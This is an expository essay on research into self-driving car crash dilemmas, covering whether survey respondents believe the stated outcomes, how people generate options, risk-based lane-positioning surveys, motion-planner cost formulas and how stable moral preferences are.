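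Random assignment can make pedestrians and passengers equally old on average, but it cannot separate the effect of being a passenger from the effect of any belief among respondents that passengers are better protected.

*Decisions in moral dilemmas* (Shou and Song, 2017) measured such beliefs in a driving dilemma, although the driver was human. Participants imagined driving a truck towards a sharp turn near a cliff when a car carrying five people suddenly stopped in front of them. They could turn the truck into a bystander or hit the car and send it off the cliff. Other participants read about a gangster who would shoot five hostages unless the participant pushed an innocent person over a cliff.

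In the second of two experiments, 401 participants read dilemmas that stated who would die and who would survive, then estimated how likely each outcome was. If they had accepted the text, every estimate would have been 100%. On average, they gave the stated deaths a probability of about 77%. They gave the stated survivals an average probability of about 68% in the truck dilemma and 40% in the hostage dilemma.

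Participants might have adjusted their estimates afterwards to justify their choices. To check this, Shou and Song asked some of them for the estimates first, and the averages were similar. They also gave a third group an extra option that avoided the dilemma. In the truck dilemma, this was to turn right and keep braking, with no deaths, and 53 of 61 people (87%) chose it. Those who did had no killing to justify, yet the group's estimates for the two original options were again similar.

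People were more willing to sacrifice one person if they thought this was likely to save the five. Once the researchers accounted for people's estimates of this likelihood, they could no longer detect a clear difference between the truck and hostage dilemmas. This suggests that what looks like a moral distinction between steering into someone and pushing someone is partly a difference in what people expect to happen.

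Moral objections to killing evidently mattered as well as expectations. Nearly all participants, including those who refused to sacrifice one person, gave estimates that implied the sacrifice would leave more survivors.

Ryazanov, Knutzen and colleagues (2018), in *Intuitive Probabilities and the Limitation of Moral Imagination*, found the same behaviour in seven studies of hypothetical dilemmas with 968 participants in total. Even when the text stated what an action would lead to, participants substituted their own estimates, and these influenced their moral judgments. Two teams using different scenarios have therefore found that stating an outcome does not ensure that people believe it. The size of the effect in a particular crash survey depends on its scenarios, and a cartoon of a car with failed brakes may prompt more or less doubt than a story about a gangster.

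Researchers can reduce the problem by stating probabilities that people might find believable. In *Trolley Problems Reimagined*, Nelkin, McKenzie and colleagues describe an experiment in which a rocket would destroy a missile that was about to kill five people, but might itself kill others. They varied the number of people at risk from the rocket and their chance of dying. Participants responded to the ratio of expected lives saved to expected lives lost, regardless of which numbers and probabilities produced it. People can therefore use stated probabilities sensibly, although they may not have believed the exact figures.

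Implausible scenarios may also bias answers in a particular direction. *When skeptical, stick with the norm* (2019) criticises the usual dilemmas for offering "implausibly few options" and reports that people who find a dilemma less plausible are more likely to follow moral rules, such as not killing, rather than minimise deaths. In a crash survey, these people might be more likely to keep the car on its existing course. The weak preference for staying on course in the Moral Machine could therefore partly reflect disbelief in the scenarios, but the recorded choices can't show whether it does.

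Respondents may add facts as well as probabilities. *Imaginative Thought*, a review of research on imagination, describes participants who were asked to think of circumstances in which someone's unfair treatment of a Muslim passenger would be morally acceptable. They rarely refused, and some supposed that the passenger had been rude, while others supposed that the passenger had been threatening and the person was protecting others. A respondent uncomfortable with killing a pedestrian might similarly imagine that the pedestrian had been careless, even if the picture shows the pedestrian crossing legally.

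The remaining possibility is that respondents answer a question about policy. "What should the self-driving car do?" can refer to this car in this crash or to all cars from now on. Someone who thinks that people crossing illegally have the same right to live as anyone else might be indifferent between killing a legal and an illegal pedestrian in a single crash. As a rule for all cars, they might still favour those who cross legally, to encourage people to obey the signals. Moral Machine respondents' preference for sparing legal crossers could come from a belief about blame or about incentives, and these have different implications for programming. If the aim is deterrence, for example, there is little reason to apply the rule to a toddler.

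Shou and Song's estimates do not help with this ambiguity, because someone may believe every stated outcome and still be thinking of a rule. A simple test would randomly assign respondents to a question about one crash or about a policy for all similar crashes, with the same victims and stated outcomes. If the answers differ, the wording matters. If a third version that specifies neither then produces answers close to those for the policy version, most respondents probably read it as a question about policy.

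### Why some options come to mind and others do not

Psychologists have studied how people narrow down the countless things they could do. *If Veganism Is Not a Choice* quotes the philosopher Iris Murdoch on a related idea: "I can only choose within the world I can see". When some vegans shop, buying meat does not occur to them, so they are not rejecting it. An observer could not tell this apart from a deliberate refusal.

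Morality seems to affect which options people see. *Morality Constrains the Default Representation of What Is Possible* (Phillips and Cushman, 2017) reports three studies of what people regard as possible. In one story, a person's car breaks down on the way to the airport. Participants judged whether it was possible for the person to do things that were ordinary (such as taking a taxi), physically impossible (such as levitating), immoral (such as hijacking a car) or irrational (such as selling the car in exchange for a ride). The stories included 144 such actions in total. Half of the participants had to answer each question within 1.5 seconds, and the others had time to reflect.

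*By default, people treat immoral actions as impossible* (Phillips, 2017) reports that participants in a hurry called immoral and irrational actions impossible almost 40% of the time, while those who reflected rarely did. Harvard Gazette's *Me, steal?* (2017) gives different figures for immoral actions, a quarter after reflection and as many as half under time pressure. Both describe a large increase under time pressure, but they disagree about how common the judgment is after reflection. Time pressure made no real difference to judgments of ordinary actions, so hurried participants were not just panicking and answering "impossible" to everything.

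Watkins and Brandt (2019) replicated this effect in *The moral landscape of war* and tested whether it would change in war, where killing enemy fighters is permissible. The severity of the act mattered (e.g. torturing a child compared with killing a person), but the war setting did not matter in the way they expected. It is therefore unclear what would happen in a crash dilemma, where every option kills someone and the usual ban on killing cannot rule any of them out.

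*Moral judgments reflect default representations of possibility* reports a follow-up that used 240 actions in 12 everyday situations, such as discovering nuts in a cake just before serving it to a class with an allergic child. The 584 participants answered one of five moral questions about each action, such as whether it was acceptable or whether someone should do it. For immoral actions, the average correlation between answers to different questions was 0.83 when people answered within about 1.5 seconds and 0.23 when they took longer. People who answered quickly were also more likely to judge merely improbable or irrational actions impermissible.

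This suggests that hurried respondents to crash surveys may hardly distinguish between what a car should do, what it may do and what it could do. Moral Machine visitors had no time limit, which makes the problem less likely there, although some may have answered quickly anyway. The problem is more likely in driving simulators, where participants have to act within seconds. A participant who never steers onto the pavement may have decided against it or may not have seen it as an option.

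Respondents may also call an option impossible even though they have pictured it. *Children's Judgments of Possibility Align With Their Judgments of Actuality* discusses young children who say that improbable or immoral events cannot happen. Yet children aged six to eight find improbable events easy to picture and impossible ones hard, so they may not mean "cannot happen" literally. Adults who are rushed into answering and call hijacking a car impossible might likewise have pictured it and be using the word to reject it.

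Phillips, Morris and Cushman (2019), in *How we know what not to think*, reviewed research from several fields and concluded that people by default consider actions that are both likely and generally valuable. However, an action that usually works well may be a poor choice in an unusual situation.

Morris, Phillips and colleagues tested this distinction in nine experiments with 3,972 people in the United States, reported in *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*. In the first, participants imagined that they had just had dental surgery and needed to avoid food that was moist, chewy or full of seeds. They had 30 seconds to choose a dinner. Afterwards, they listed every food that had come to mind, including those they had quickly rejected. They then rated how much they liked each food in general and how well it suited the doctor's instructions.

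Of the foods that came to mind, 66% were ones that participants liked more than average, and 13% were ones they liked less. Suitability had a much weaker influence, with 49% of the foods rated above the midpoint and 33% below it. But when participants chose from their own lists, suitability was decisive, and 85% of the chosen foods were above the midpoint. People thus seem to draw up a short list out of habit, typically of two to four items in these experiments, and then choose from it carefully.

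Other experiments ruled out the explanation that suitable foods just happened to be popular. Participants first learned to associate each month of the year with a number of points. They then had to name a month whose third letter came late in the alphabet, a task for which the points were irrelevant. Months with high points still came to mind slightly more often, but had no detectable advantage in the final choice. The habit of thinking of liked options also persisted when it didn't help. Participants asked for the dinner they would least want thought of liked foods over six times as often as those asked for the dinner they would most want thought of disliked foods.

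None of these experiments involved driving. If the same process applies to driving, people who read about failed brakes will still think of braking first, because braking usually works. Scraping along a wall would come to mind less often, because drivers normally try to avoid walls. This would be especially misleading in the crash example, where scraping along the wall is the best option because it would save everyone.

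One of the experiments gives a reason to doubt this prediction. Morris and colleagues compared people who had learned which months earned points with people who had learned which months lost the fewest. High-value months came to mind more often in the first group, but there was no clear effect in the second. A crash dilemma is a choice among losses, and few people have experience choosing between fatal crashes. Past value may therefore have little influence on which options come to mind, or people may draw on options from ordinary driving, where they do have experience.

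### Asking respondents what they considered

These studies' methods would be fairly easy to add to a crash survey. After each answer, researchers could ask respondents to list everything they had thought the car might do, as Morris and colleagues did with food. The researchers could then ask how likely each group was to die if the car stayed or swerved, as Shou and Song did with the truck.

When people are asked after choosing which options they considered, they may forget those they dismissed immediately, or invent some to appear thoughtful. Asking before the choice would avoid the memory problem but could make them think of new options. Morris and colleagues asked afterwards for this reason, and found that people reported more options when they had longer to think, as we would expect if the lists were at least partly accurate. The extra questions would lengthen the survey, so researchers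 could ask them for only a few dilemmas, or ask only a random sample of respondents.

Even imperfect lists would improve the analysis of the crash example, where the analyst had to guess how likely the respondent was to have thought of the wall. If someone lists the wall and still wants the car to stay, that is evidence that they care more about damage, and the 88% figure applies. If they list only staying and swerving, the two hypotheses remain equally likely.

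## Do crash dilemmas represent what vehicles actually decide?

The car in a crash dilemma chooses once between options that all cause serious harm. A real self-driving car adjusts its speed and position many times a second, almost always without anyone getting hurt. Critics conclude that crash dilemmas are a poor guide to designing vehicles. Defenders reply that dilemmas isolate values that matter in any collision, and that even uneventful driving puts some people in more danger than others.

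### The case against crash dilemmas

The psychologist Julian De Freitas and colleagues argued in *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas* (2020) that crash dilemmas are too contrived to inform engineering or policy. They reasoned that true dilemmas are rare, and that a car could hardly detect one in time or carry out its decision.

The rarer dilemmas are, the harder it is to detect them reliably. Suppose one emergency in a million is a true dilemma, and a detector classifies 99.9% of emergencies correctly. Out of a billion emergencies, it would detect 999 of the 1,000 true dilemmas but also raise about a million false alarms. A car that chose a victim at every alarm would nearly always do so when it could have avoided killing anyone.

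The car would also have to recognise the people at risk. Axios' *Why the "trolley problem" is the wrong way to think about AVs* (2019) said a car was unlikely to be able to detect personal details, let alone someone's profession. That is a good reason to ignore the Moral Machine's results on doctors and executives. This limitation matters less for broader categories, and Axios accepted that developers may teach cars to prioritise avoiding pedestrians over parked cars.

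*Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (Keeling, 2019) summarises the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's objection about control. A car going slowly enough to make a meaningful decision can usually avoid the crash altogether. At speeds where a crash is unavoidable, the car probably lacks the control to decide whom to hit.

Davnall (2019) went further and argued that braking in a straight line is always less risky than swerving in such a situation, because grip that a tyre uses for turning is not available for braking. If a car is travelling at 50 km/h and can slow by 8 metres per second every second, full braking reduces its speed to about 21 km/h by the time it hits someone who steps out 10 metres ahead. If the car instead uses most of its grip to swerve, it may hit whoever is at the side at close to its original speed.

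The Moral Machine avoids Davnall's argument by assuming that the brakes suddenly fail, but this adds another rare event to the scenario. The car's sensors and steering must also still work perfectly.

Axios also said there is no evidence that human drivers have had to choose instantly between two fatal outcomes with no alternative. The truck driver in Ithaca who lost his brakes and hit a café is close to a counterexample, but he may have had other options that nobody recorded, and one case does not show that such dilemmas are common. In 2021, De Freitas and co-authors proposed that regulators instead test whether automated vehicles have the common sense to handle ordinary driving.

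### Why rare cases might still matter

Defenders of crash dilemmas can accept that they are rare. Science in the Classroom's *Driving on autopilot*, an annotated version of the 2016 paper on the social dilemma, points out that even unlikely events will happen once millions of automated vehicles are on the road. If one driverless ride in 100 million led to a dilemma, California's 1.5 million monthly rides would produce one about every five and a half years. That may justify deciding on a rule, but it hardly makes the rule an engineering priority.

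Keeling argues that crash dilemmas would be useful even if no car ever faced one. He compares them to the ideal gas law, which describes a gas whose particles take up no space. No such gas exists, yet the law predicts fairly well how real gases respond to changes in pressure or temperature. Similarly, a simplified dilemma may reveal a consideration that also matters in more complicated cases.

De Freitas, Anthony and Alvarez wrote that the main safety goal for any driver is to avoid harm. Keeling tests this claim with a case in which a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. A self-driving car could accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing one person and saving the crowd, or it could brake and let the motorcyclist hit the crowd. If avoiding harm is all that matters, the car must kill the motorcyclist. Keeling thinks the car is allowed to brake, which suggests that the difference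 between killing people and letting them die also matters. That difference could arise in a real collision even if this particular one never happens.

However, a "main goal" need not be the only goal. De Freitas and colleagues could agree that the car should brake and still be right that better sensors will save more lives than better answers to dilemmas. Keeling accepts that dilemmas will not help anyone build a car that avoids harm better. He also rejects algorithms that use dilemmas to decide whom a car may hit, because they assume knowledge the car will not have and depend on explicit rules, which do not fit the way engineers usually build these systems. He wants engineers to use dilemmas to learn what matters, but not as instructions for the car.

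This argument supports philosophers' use of dilemmas better than it supports the surveys. A philosopher needs only one convincing case to show that a consideration matters, but a survey's estimates of how much age or the number of people matters have to hold outside the scenarios. Scientists trust the ideal gas law because they have measured how far real gases depart from it. The equivalent check for crash surveys is to add risk to the scenarios and see whether people's answers change.

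Some philosophers expect people's judgments to change a great deal when outcomes are uncertain. Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids argue that reasoning about risk is categorically different from reasoning about known outcomes. Keeling replies that a decision under risk depends on how good or bad each possible outcome is and how likely it is. Dilemmas address only the value of outcomes, but that value has to be settled before anyone can calculate an expected value. Keeling's argument works if people judge an outcome the same way whatever its probability, which researchers can test.

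### Statistical trolleys

Another defence is that the dilemma also arises in ordinary traffic. In *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, who also co-authored the Moral Machine study, argued that small risks add up to "statistical" trolley problems. A car's position in its lane makes almost no difference on any one trip, but over millions of trips it affects how many people of each kind die.

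Self-driving cars sometimes pass between a cyclist and an oncoming lorry. In a hypothetical example, six cyclists and two car passengers die per billion such manoeuvres if the cars keep closer to the cyclist, and three cyclists and four passengers die if they keep closer to the lorry. A manufacturer that programs the cars' position is choosing between these two results, even though no individual car chooses a victim.

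This argument answers the objection about rarity, because every car that passes a cyclist divides risk this way. It also answers much of the objection about detection, since the car needs to recognise only a cyclist and a lorry. In *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2016), Goodall similarly argued that vehicles must constantly weigh dangerous actions against each other. He thought dilemmas were useful for starting discussion and testing ethical theories, but that critics could easily dismiss them as unrealistic.

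But a statistical trolley differs from a crash dilemma in ways that could affect people's answers. In a dilemma, a collision is certain and only its victims vary, whereas a manoeuvre on the road can change both the chance of a collision and its severity, and people may disagree about how to weigh one against the other. Suppose one manoeuvre has a one in two chance of killing one person, and another has a one in three chance of killing two. The first causes fewer expected deaths (0.5 compared with 0.67), but the second is more likely to leave everyone alive. We can't infer which a respondent would prefer from their answer about certain deaths.

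Crash dilemmas also specify who would be harmed by each choice, whereas a real vehicle's rules are set before anyone knows who the victims will be. The same person may cycle to work on Monday and take a driverless taxi on Tuesday, so a rule that shifts risk towards passengers could still reduce that person's total risk.

Most importantly, crash dilemmas leave out options that could avoid the crash. The car can often slow down and wait behind the cyclist until the lorry has gone, which might prevent nearly all the deaths and add only a few seconds to the journey. Combining responses to a million dilemmas doesn't correct this omission, because none of the dilemmas includes such an option.

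### Judgments under risk and uncertainty

*The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel, 2024) reports three online studies by Krügel and Matthias Uhl that tested whether risk changes people's judgments. The 1,011 participants, all U.S. residents, each judged one scenario. In the standard trolley problem, 92% would divert the trolley to kill one person instead of five. When the five had a 1% chance of escaping, 91% would.

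The next study raised the five people's chance of survival to 20%, 50% and 80%. Support for diverting the trolley fell gradually, to 49% when their chance of survival was 80%. At that point, either choice leads to one expected death, because diverting the trolley kills one person for certain and not diverting it carries a one in five chance of killing five. We would therefore expect an almost even split if people mainly wanted to minimise expected deaths.

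In the last study, an empty self-driving car approached a narrow stretch of road and had to endanger either five road workers or one. The chance of an accident was always 1% for the single worker and between 0.2% and 1% for the group. The answers were virtually the same as in the trolley study, where the risks were far larger. When the two risks were equal, for example, 90% of participants wanted the car to endanger the single worker.

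These results count against the view that people judge risky cases in a categorically different way. They support the statistical trolley argument as far as it concerns numbers of people, but they don't show whether a preference for the young would also hold in risky cases. All the scenarios still offered just two options. Each of the ten scenarios had only about 100 participants, so a difference of several percentage points between two of them could be due to chance.

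Participants in those studies knew the probabilities. In *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?*, Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues (2019) also examined uncertainty, where the probabilities are unknown. Their two experiments had 1,638 participants. In the first, a car could stay in its lane and brake hard, but might hit a pedestrian on the crossing, or it could swerve, but might hit a bystander on the pavement.

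Participants' preferences varied considerably with the probabilities when they knew them. Preferences varied less when they did not, and about 70% of participants chose to stay in the lane if the danger to the bystander was unknown, according to Mobility Lab. Meder and colleagues concluded that people regard staying in the lane and making an emergency stop as a reasonable default, even when it does not minimise the expected loss.

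The researchers also asked how likely a collision would have to be before the car should swerve. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) reports that participants were more likely to answer "never swerve" for an autonomous car than for a human driver. The review also reports that only 872 of the 1,648 people who started the experiment were included in the analysis. The others dropped out, had taken part before or did not know the language well enough. Losing almost half the sample makes the exact percentages less reliable.

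In the second experiment, participants learned that the car had already hit someone. A bad outcome affected their opinion of swerving more than their opinion of staying in the lane. A manufacturer that expects people to judge its cars after accidents would therefore have another reason to prefer the default of staying in the lane.

The public's default matches Davnall's advice to brake in a straight line, but participants may have chosen it for different reasons, such as expecting braking to reduce the harm or objecting to steering a car at a bystander. The Moral Machine cannot separate these reasons because staying on course in its scenarios involves no braking. The weak preference it found for staying on course is therefore poor evidence of how many people would support an emergency stop.

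### A car between two road users

Another study in Krügel's dissertation, again with Uhl, replaced the choice between two outcomes with a range of positions. In December 2021, 1,807 people in Germany took part in an online survey that was representative by age (18 to 69), gender and federal state. Participants saw a self-driving car travelling between two other road users and could move it left or right in 99 steps to where they thought it should drive.

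The instructions stated that a collision was very unlikely but possible, that it would kill everyone involved, and that the car could not hit both neighbours. The closer the car came to one of them, the more likely it was to hit that one. Red bars on the screen showed these probabilities. The total chance of a collision was lowest in the middle position and rose increasingly steeply towards either side. People had to answer two questions about the setup correctly to continue.

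Each participant saw just one of 29 traffic situations, with the yellow car starting at a random position. In 24 situations, it drove between two cars with different numbers of passengers. In the other five, a cyclist was on the right. The yellow car was sometimes empty and sometimes carried the participant. The researchers also mirrored the situations with cars on both sides, so that a general preference for the left or right could not explain the results.

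The example below uses invented probabilities to show why people might leave the middle. The car on the left has five people in it, and the car on the right has one.

| Position of the yellow car | Chance of hitting the left car | Chance of hitting the right car | Total chance of a collision | Expected deaths in the other cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the middle | 10 in a billion | 10 in a billion | 20 in a billion | 60 per billion trips |
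| Further right | 5 in a billion | 20 in a billion | 25 in a billion | 45 per billion trips |

Moving right causes more collisions but fewer deaths. If the participant is in the yellow car, moving right also increases their own chance of dying from 20 to 25 in a billion.

On average, participants moved the car away from the vehicle with more passengers, and moved it further when the difference in numbers was greater. With one passenger on each side, they left it almost exactly in the middle. Minimizing collisions, which engineers usually treat as the main aim, would therefore not match what these participants wanted.

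The results were very similar when participants imagined themselves in the yellow car. They still moved it towards the car with fewer passengers, which put them at greater risk than the middle position. The researchers also compared situations in which the total number of potential victims was the same with and without the participant, and again found no significant difference.

Cyclists received slightly more room than a car with one passenger, although the difference was not statistically clear when there was one person on each side. Cyclists' greater vulnerability could not justify the extra room, because every collision was fatal for everyone involved. The researchers suggested that people might favour cyclists because cyclists put others in less danger.

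Misunderstanding of the task is unlikely to explain why participants accepted the extra risk. The researchers invited some of them back and asked where the risk to themselves would be lowest. Of the 108 who took part, 51 answered by positioning the car, and their average was 49.5, almost exactly the middle. The other 57 compared two pictures, and 50 of them chose correctly. In a final question without pictures, 99 of the 108 gave the right answer.

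It is less clear that the study overturns the social dilemma. The researchers concluded that people are more altruistic when they face a small risk than when they face certain death. This is plausible, since someone may enter a burning building to save someone else if there is a good chance of getting out. But the researchers asked participants where the car should drive, not which car they would buy. In the 2015 studies, people who imagined themselves as passengers also gave fairly selfless answers about what was moral, and the conflict appeared mainly when they considered buying a car.

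The participants also risked nothing. The researchers proposed a further study in which people would lose money whenever "their" car crashed, to test whether they identified with its passenger. The averages are also ambiguous, because everyone moving the car a little could produce the same average as a minority moving it a long way.

The 99 positions are a clear improvement on two pictures, because they let people compromise. But participants could choose only the car's position in the lane. They could not slow the car down, let another vehicle go ahead or leave a bigger gap, so anyone who would have preferred one of these had to express that preference as a lane position.

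### Agreement across eight countries

Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, then surveyed almost 11,000 people in eight culturally diverse countries. In every country, the vast majority took the severity of accidents into account instead of simply minimising their probability. The balance between the two hardly differed between countries. There was no sign of the social dilemma in any country.

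Unlike the German study, this survey accounted for cyclists' greater vulnerability, and it found no country where respondents gave them extra protection beyond that. The slight preference for cyclists in the German study may therefore have been due to chance or to the unusual assumption that every collision kills everyone.

Krügel and Uhl concluded that a global consensus would be easier to reach on how to divide risk than on crash dilemmas. Responses did differ more across the Moral Machine's three clusters of countries than in the risk survey, but most noticeably over age, status, gender and fitness, which the risk survey left out. Moral Machine visitors in every country clearly favoured saving the larger group, and the number of lives is the factor closest to what the risk survey measured.

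Some of the agreement may therefore come from leaving out personal characteristics, and some from asking about small risks instead of certain death. To separate the two, researchers could ask people in the same countries about both small risks and certain death, with and without information about age. Either way, if vehicles can't reliably detect status and shouldn't act on gender, disagreement about those attributes may not prevent a common policy on lane position.

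### Everyday driving

Most driving decisions do not involve even a small risk of death. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, itself a study of dilemmas, concedes that dilemmas greatly exaggerate the moral decisions vehicles face every day. It suggests studying questions such as how aggressively a car should overtake or whether it may speed when a passenger is seriously ill.

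Cecchini, Brantley and Dubljević (2023), in *Moral judgment in realistic traffic scenarios*, proposed moving research in this direction. They use the Agent-Deed-Consequences model, which holds that people judge behaviour by the person's character and intentions, whether the act follows the rules, and what happens as a result. In one of the group's scenarios, a parent is driving a child to school when the traffic light turns yellow. Researchers can vary whether the parent is caring or abusive, whether they stop or speed up, and whether the child arrives on time or misses school because of a minor crash.

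In a 2025 test with written scenarios, philosophers who held different ethical theories reached the same conclusions about driving, according to NC State, where most of the research team works. In *Goodness behind a wheel*, Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026) compared written scenarios with video clips. The 457 professional ethicists in their first study rated the driver's behaviour from 1 to 10. The driver's good character raised the average rating by 2.4 points, and avoiding a collision raised it by 1.1.

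The effect of obeying the rules depended on the format. Ethicists who watched the clips rated rule-following 1.7 points higher than rule-breaking, while those who read the text rated it 1.4 points lower. The researchers had not expected this and could not fully explain it. In a second study, 146 students watched clips on a 360-degree screen and rated good character, rule-following and safe outcomes more favourably than their opposites. Character again had the largest effect.

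These scenarios involve familiar behaviour, so participants have less reason to doubt that they could happen. But all the drivers were human. A self-driving car cannot be an abusive parent, although people may see its driving style as considerate or aggressive. The researchers acknowledged that the strong portrayals of cruelty and kindness may also have exaggerated the importance of character. Participants rated what a driver had done without comparing it with the alternatives, so their answers do not show how a car should divide risk.

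### Putting risk preferences into a motion planner

A motion planner is the software that decides where a vehicle will go over the next few seconds. A simple planner could compare the feasible manoeuvres by giving each one a cost:

Cost = sum over all road users i of w(i) × p(i) × s(i) + t × delay

Here p(i) is the probability that the manoeuvre harms road user i, s(i) is how severe the harm would be, w(i) is the weight the planner gives to that person, and t is the penalty for each second of delay. The car carries out the manoeuvre with the lowest total. Patents granted to Google and Waymo between 2014 and 2019 describe a similar calculation, in which the car multiplies the size of each possible bad event by its probability and adds up the results. The patents show that the idea exists outside philosophy, though not that the companies' cars work this way.

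The table applies the formula to the earlier example of the cyclist and the lorry, with waiting as a third option. The figures are deaths per billion manoeuvres, and every death counts as equally severe.

| Manoeuvre | Cyclists killed | Passengers killed | Cost with equal weights | Cost if passengers count double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass closer to the cyclist | 6 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Pass closer to the lorry | 3 | 4 | 7 | 11 |
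| Wait behind the cyclist | 1 | 0 | 1 + delay | 1 + delay |

If the car must pass at once, its position on the road depends on the weights. With equal weights it keeps closer to the lorry, and if passengers count double it keeps closer to the cyclist. Waiting saves at least six more lives, but a billion ten-second waits add up to about 317 years. Whether the car should wait depends on t, and neither crash dilemmas nor the German positioning task provides any information about it.

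Researchers could estimate the weights from the positions people choose. In the yellow car example, suppose that each step to the right raises the chance of hitting the right car by some percentage and lowers the chance of hitting the left car by the same percentage. The best position is where one more step would add as much expected harm on the right as it removes on the left. Someone who stops where a collision on the right is four times as likely as one on the left therefore treats the collision on the left as four times as bad. That is slightly less than the ratio of lives, which is five to one. The estimate is rough because it assumes that people read the red bars accurately.

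In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a planner accounts for other people's risk. Most planners consider only the risk to their own vehicle or assume that both sides face the same risk, though the risks often differ. A collision with a car is far more dangerous for a cyclist than for the car's passengers, and a driver being overtaken in their blind spot cannot predict what the overtaking car will do.

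They defined risk as the expected severity of a collision and compared three costs, each added up over the planner's short look into the future:

Egoistic cost = average of the car's own risks from each of the other road users

Altruistic cost = average of the other road users' risks from the car

Collective cost = (egoistic cost + altruistic cost) / 2

The planner balanced the chosen cost against efficient travel. The researchers tested it in 683 simulated scenarios at junctions, merging lanes and on a motorway. They ran each scenario once with the egoistic cost and three times with each of the other two costs, for low, moderate and high uncertainty among other road users about what the car would do.

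Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective one increased the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and reduced that of each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%. The altruistic planner had the highest total risk because it accepted too much danger to the car itself. At one junction, the egoistic car turned left ahead of another vehicle, while the collective car stopped to let it pass. The collective car did accelerate and merge into a narrow gap when other road users could predict its movements well, but it slowed down and took a larger gap when they could not.

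This trade goes in the same direction as the one in the German survey, where people also accepted a little more risk for the car's passenger to protect others. However, the simulated road users never reacted to the car, so a driver who would have braked in reality kept going. The researchers also set the levels of uncertainty by hand. The percentages are therefore better evidence that the choice of cost matters than of how many injuries it would prevent.

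Tolksdorf and colleagues chose to give equal weight to the car's risk and other people's. A survey could inform that choice, but some moral decisions in the formula are less obvious. Because the altruistic cost is an average across other road users, adding a distant vehicle that faces no risk halves the cost of endangering a lone cyclist, while the benefit of travelling faster stays the same. Few people would think to raise this, and few surveys would ask about it.

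A single total can also hide who bears the risk. Suppose a new fleet cuts passenger deaths from 100 to 50 a year but doubles pedestrian deaths from 20 to 40. Total deaths still fall, from 120 to 90. Philip Koopman and William Widen argue that an acceptably safe vehicle must meet several criteria at once, including limits on shifting risk to vulnerable people. A planner could apply such a limit by rejecting any manoeuvre that exposes a pedestrian to more than a set level of risk before comparing the remaining options. Researchers would then need to ask people the most risk a car may impose on a pedestrian, as well as how they would trade one person's risk against another's.

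## Are the answers stable, and do they predict behaviour?

A car programmed with weights from a survey would apply them for years, although most respondents answered only once, in a few minutes. Their answers could be a poor guide for three separate reasons. The same person might answer differently next week. The answer might depend on the wording, on a detail of the picture, or on whose place the respondent imagines taking. And people might act differently when they face a real choice. Someone could give the same answer every week, change it when the question puts them inside the car, and then do something that matches neither answer when they are driving.

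### Asking the same question twice

The most thorough studies that ask people the same questions repeatedly concern kidney transplants, not vehicles. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as how many years of life they would gain. Participants answered 60 questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six pairs of patients appeared in every session. The researchers shuffled the patients' positions and the order of the features to make these pairs harder to recognise. They analysed answers from 19 people in one study and 52 in another.

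When nearly everyone favoured the same patient in a pair, participants gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time. On pairs that divided participants, they departed from their usual answer about 10% to 14% of the time (the abstract gives 10% to 18%). Only 5 of the 52 people in the larger study never changed their answer on any repeated pair. Someone who departs from their usual answer 13% of the time will give conflicting answers on two randomly chosen occasions about 23% of the time (2 × 0.13 × 0.87).

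Carelessness does not seem to be the main reason people changed their answers. In the larger study, participants had to confirm each choice or go back, and they went back less than 2% of the time. They also took longer when they gave an answer that differed from their usual one. The researchers estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature and used those weights to score the patients. Answers changed most often when the two patients had nearly equal scores, as a logit model would predict.

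This is inconvenient for researchers, because close calls reveal the most about how a person trades one feature against another. Some surveys use active learning, in which a computer chooses each question to be as informative as possible. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) advises researchers to consider how variable people's answers are likely to be before relying on active learning.

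Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs of patients, only about six percentage points more than models of different people. But even for an artificial respondent who always followed a fixed rule, the models agreed on only about 88% of pairs. More than half of the apparent inconsistency therefore comes from estimating a model from 60 answers.

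Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the kidney study with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. Participants changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time on average, and more often when some features favoured one patient and some favoured the other. Over 1,200 people had passed the attention checks, so about two thirds dropped out before completing three sessions, and those who stayed may have been unusually conscientious.

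Boerstler and colleagues cautioned that questions about vehicles might give very different results. The closest evidence comes from *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022), which used six trolley-type dilemmas. The 288 participants, mostly British, rated each action twice on a seven-point scale, about a week apart. On average, 14% of ratings crossed the midpoint, ranging from 8% to 20% depending on the dilemma. Just over half of the participants reversed at least one of their six judgments.

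Instability of this size would not undermine the Moral Machine's main averages, and may even mean that they are too low. If visitors accidentally gave the opposite of their real preference in 10% of the age dilemmas, correcting those errors would raise the share of decisions that spared the young from 74.5% to about 81%, and the AMCE from 0.49 to about 0.61. Instability is a bigger problem for models of individual voters, since one or two of each person's 13 answers might be different next week.

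### A different seat and less time

Repeating a question word for word cannot show whether the answer depends on how the case is presented. In *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, Darius-Aurel Frank and colleagues report seven studies that varied the respondent's viewpoint and thinking time. Participants saw pictures adapted from the Moral Machine and imagined being the pedestrian, the passenger or an observer. In most of the online studies, they had 5 or 30 seconds to answer.

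In the simplest dilemma, the car had to kill either one pedestrian or its only passenger. Of the participants under time pressure, 21.5% sacrificed the pedestrian, compared with 36.5% of those with more time. Viewpoint made a smaller difference. When participants imagined being the pedestrian, 23% sacrificed the pedestrian, compared with 32% when they imagined being the passenger, so most chose to spare the pedestrian even when it meant their own death. The second study reversed the car's default path, so that it would hit a barrier unless it swerved, and the answers hardly changed. This suggests that a preference for swerving does not fully explain why participants spared the pedestrian.

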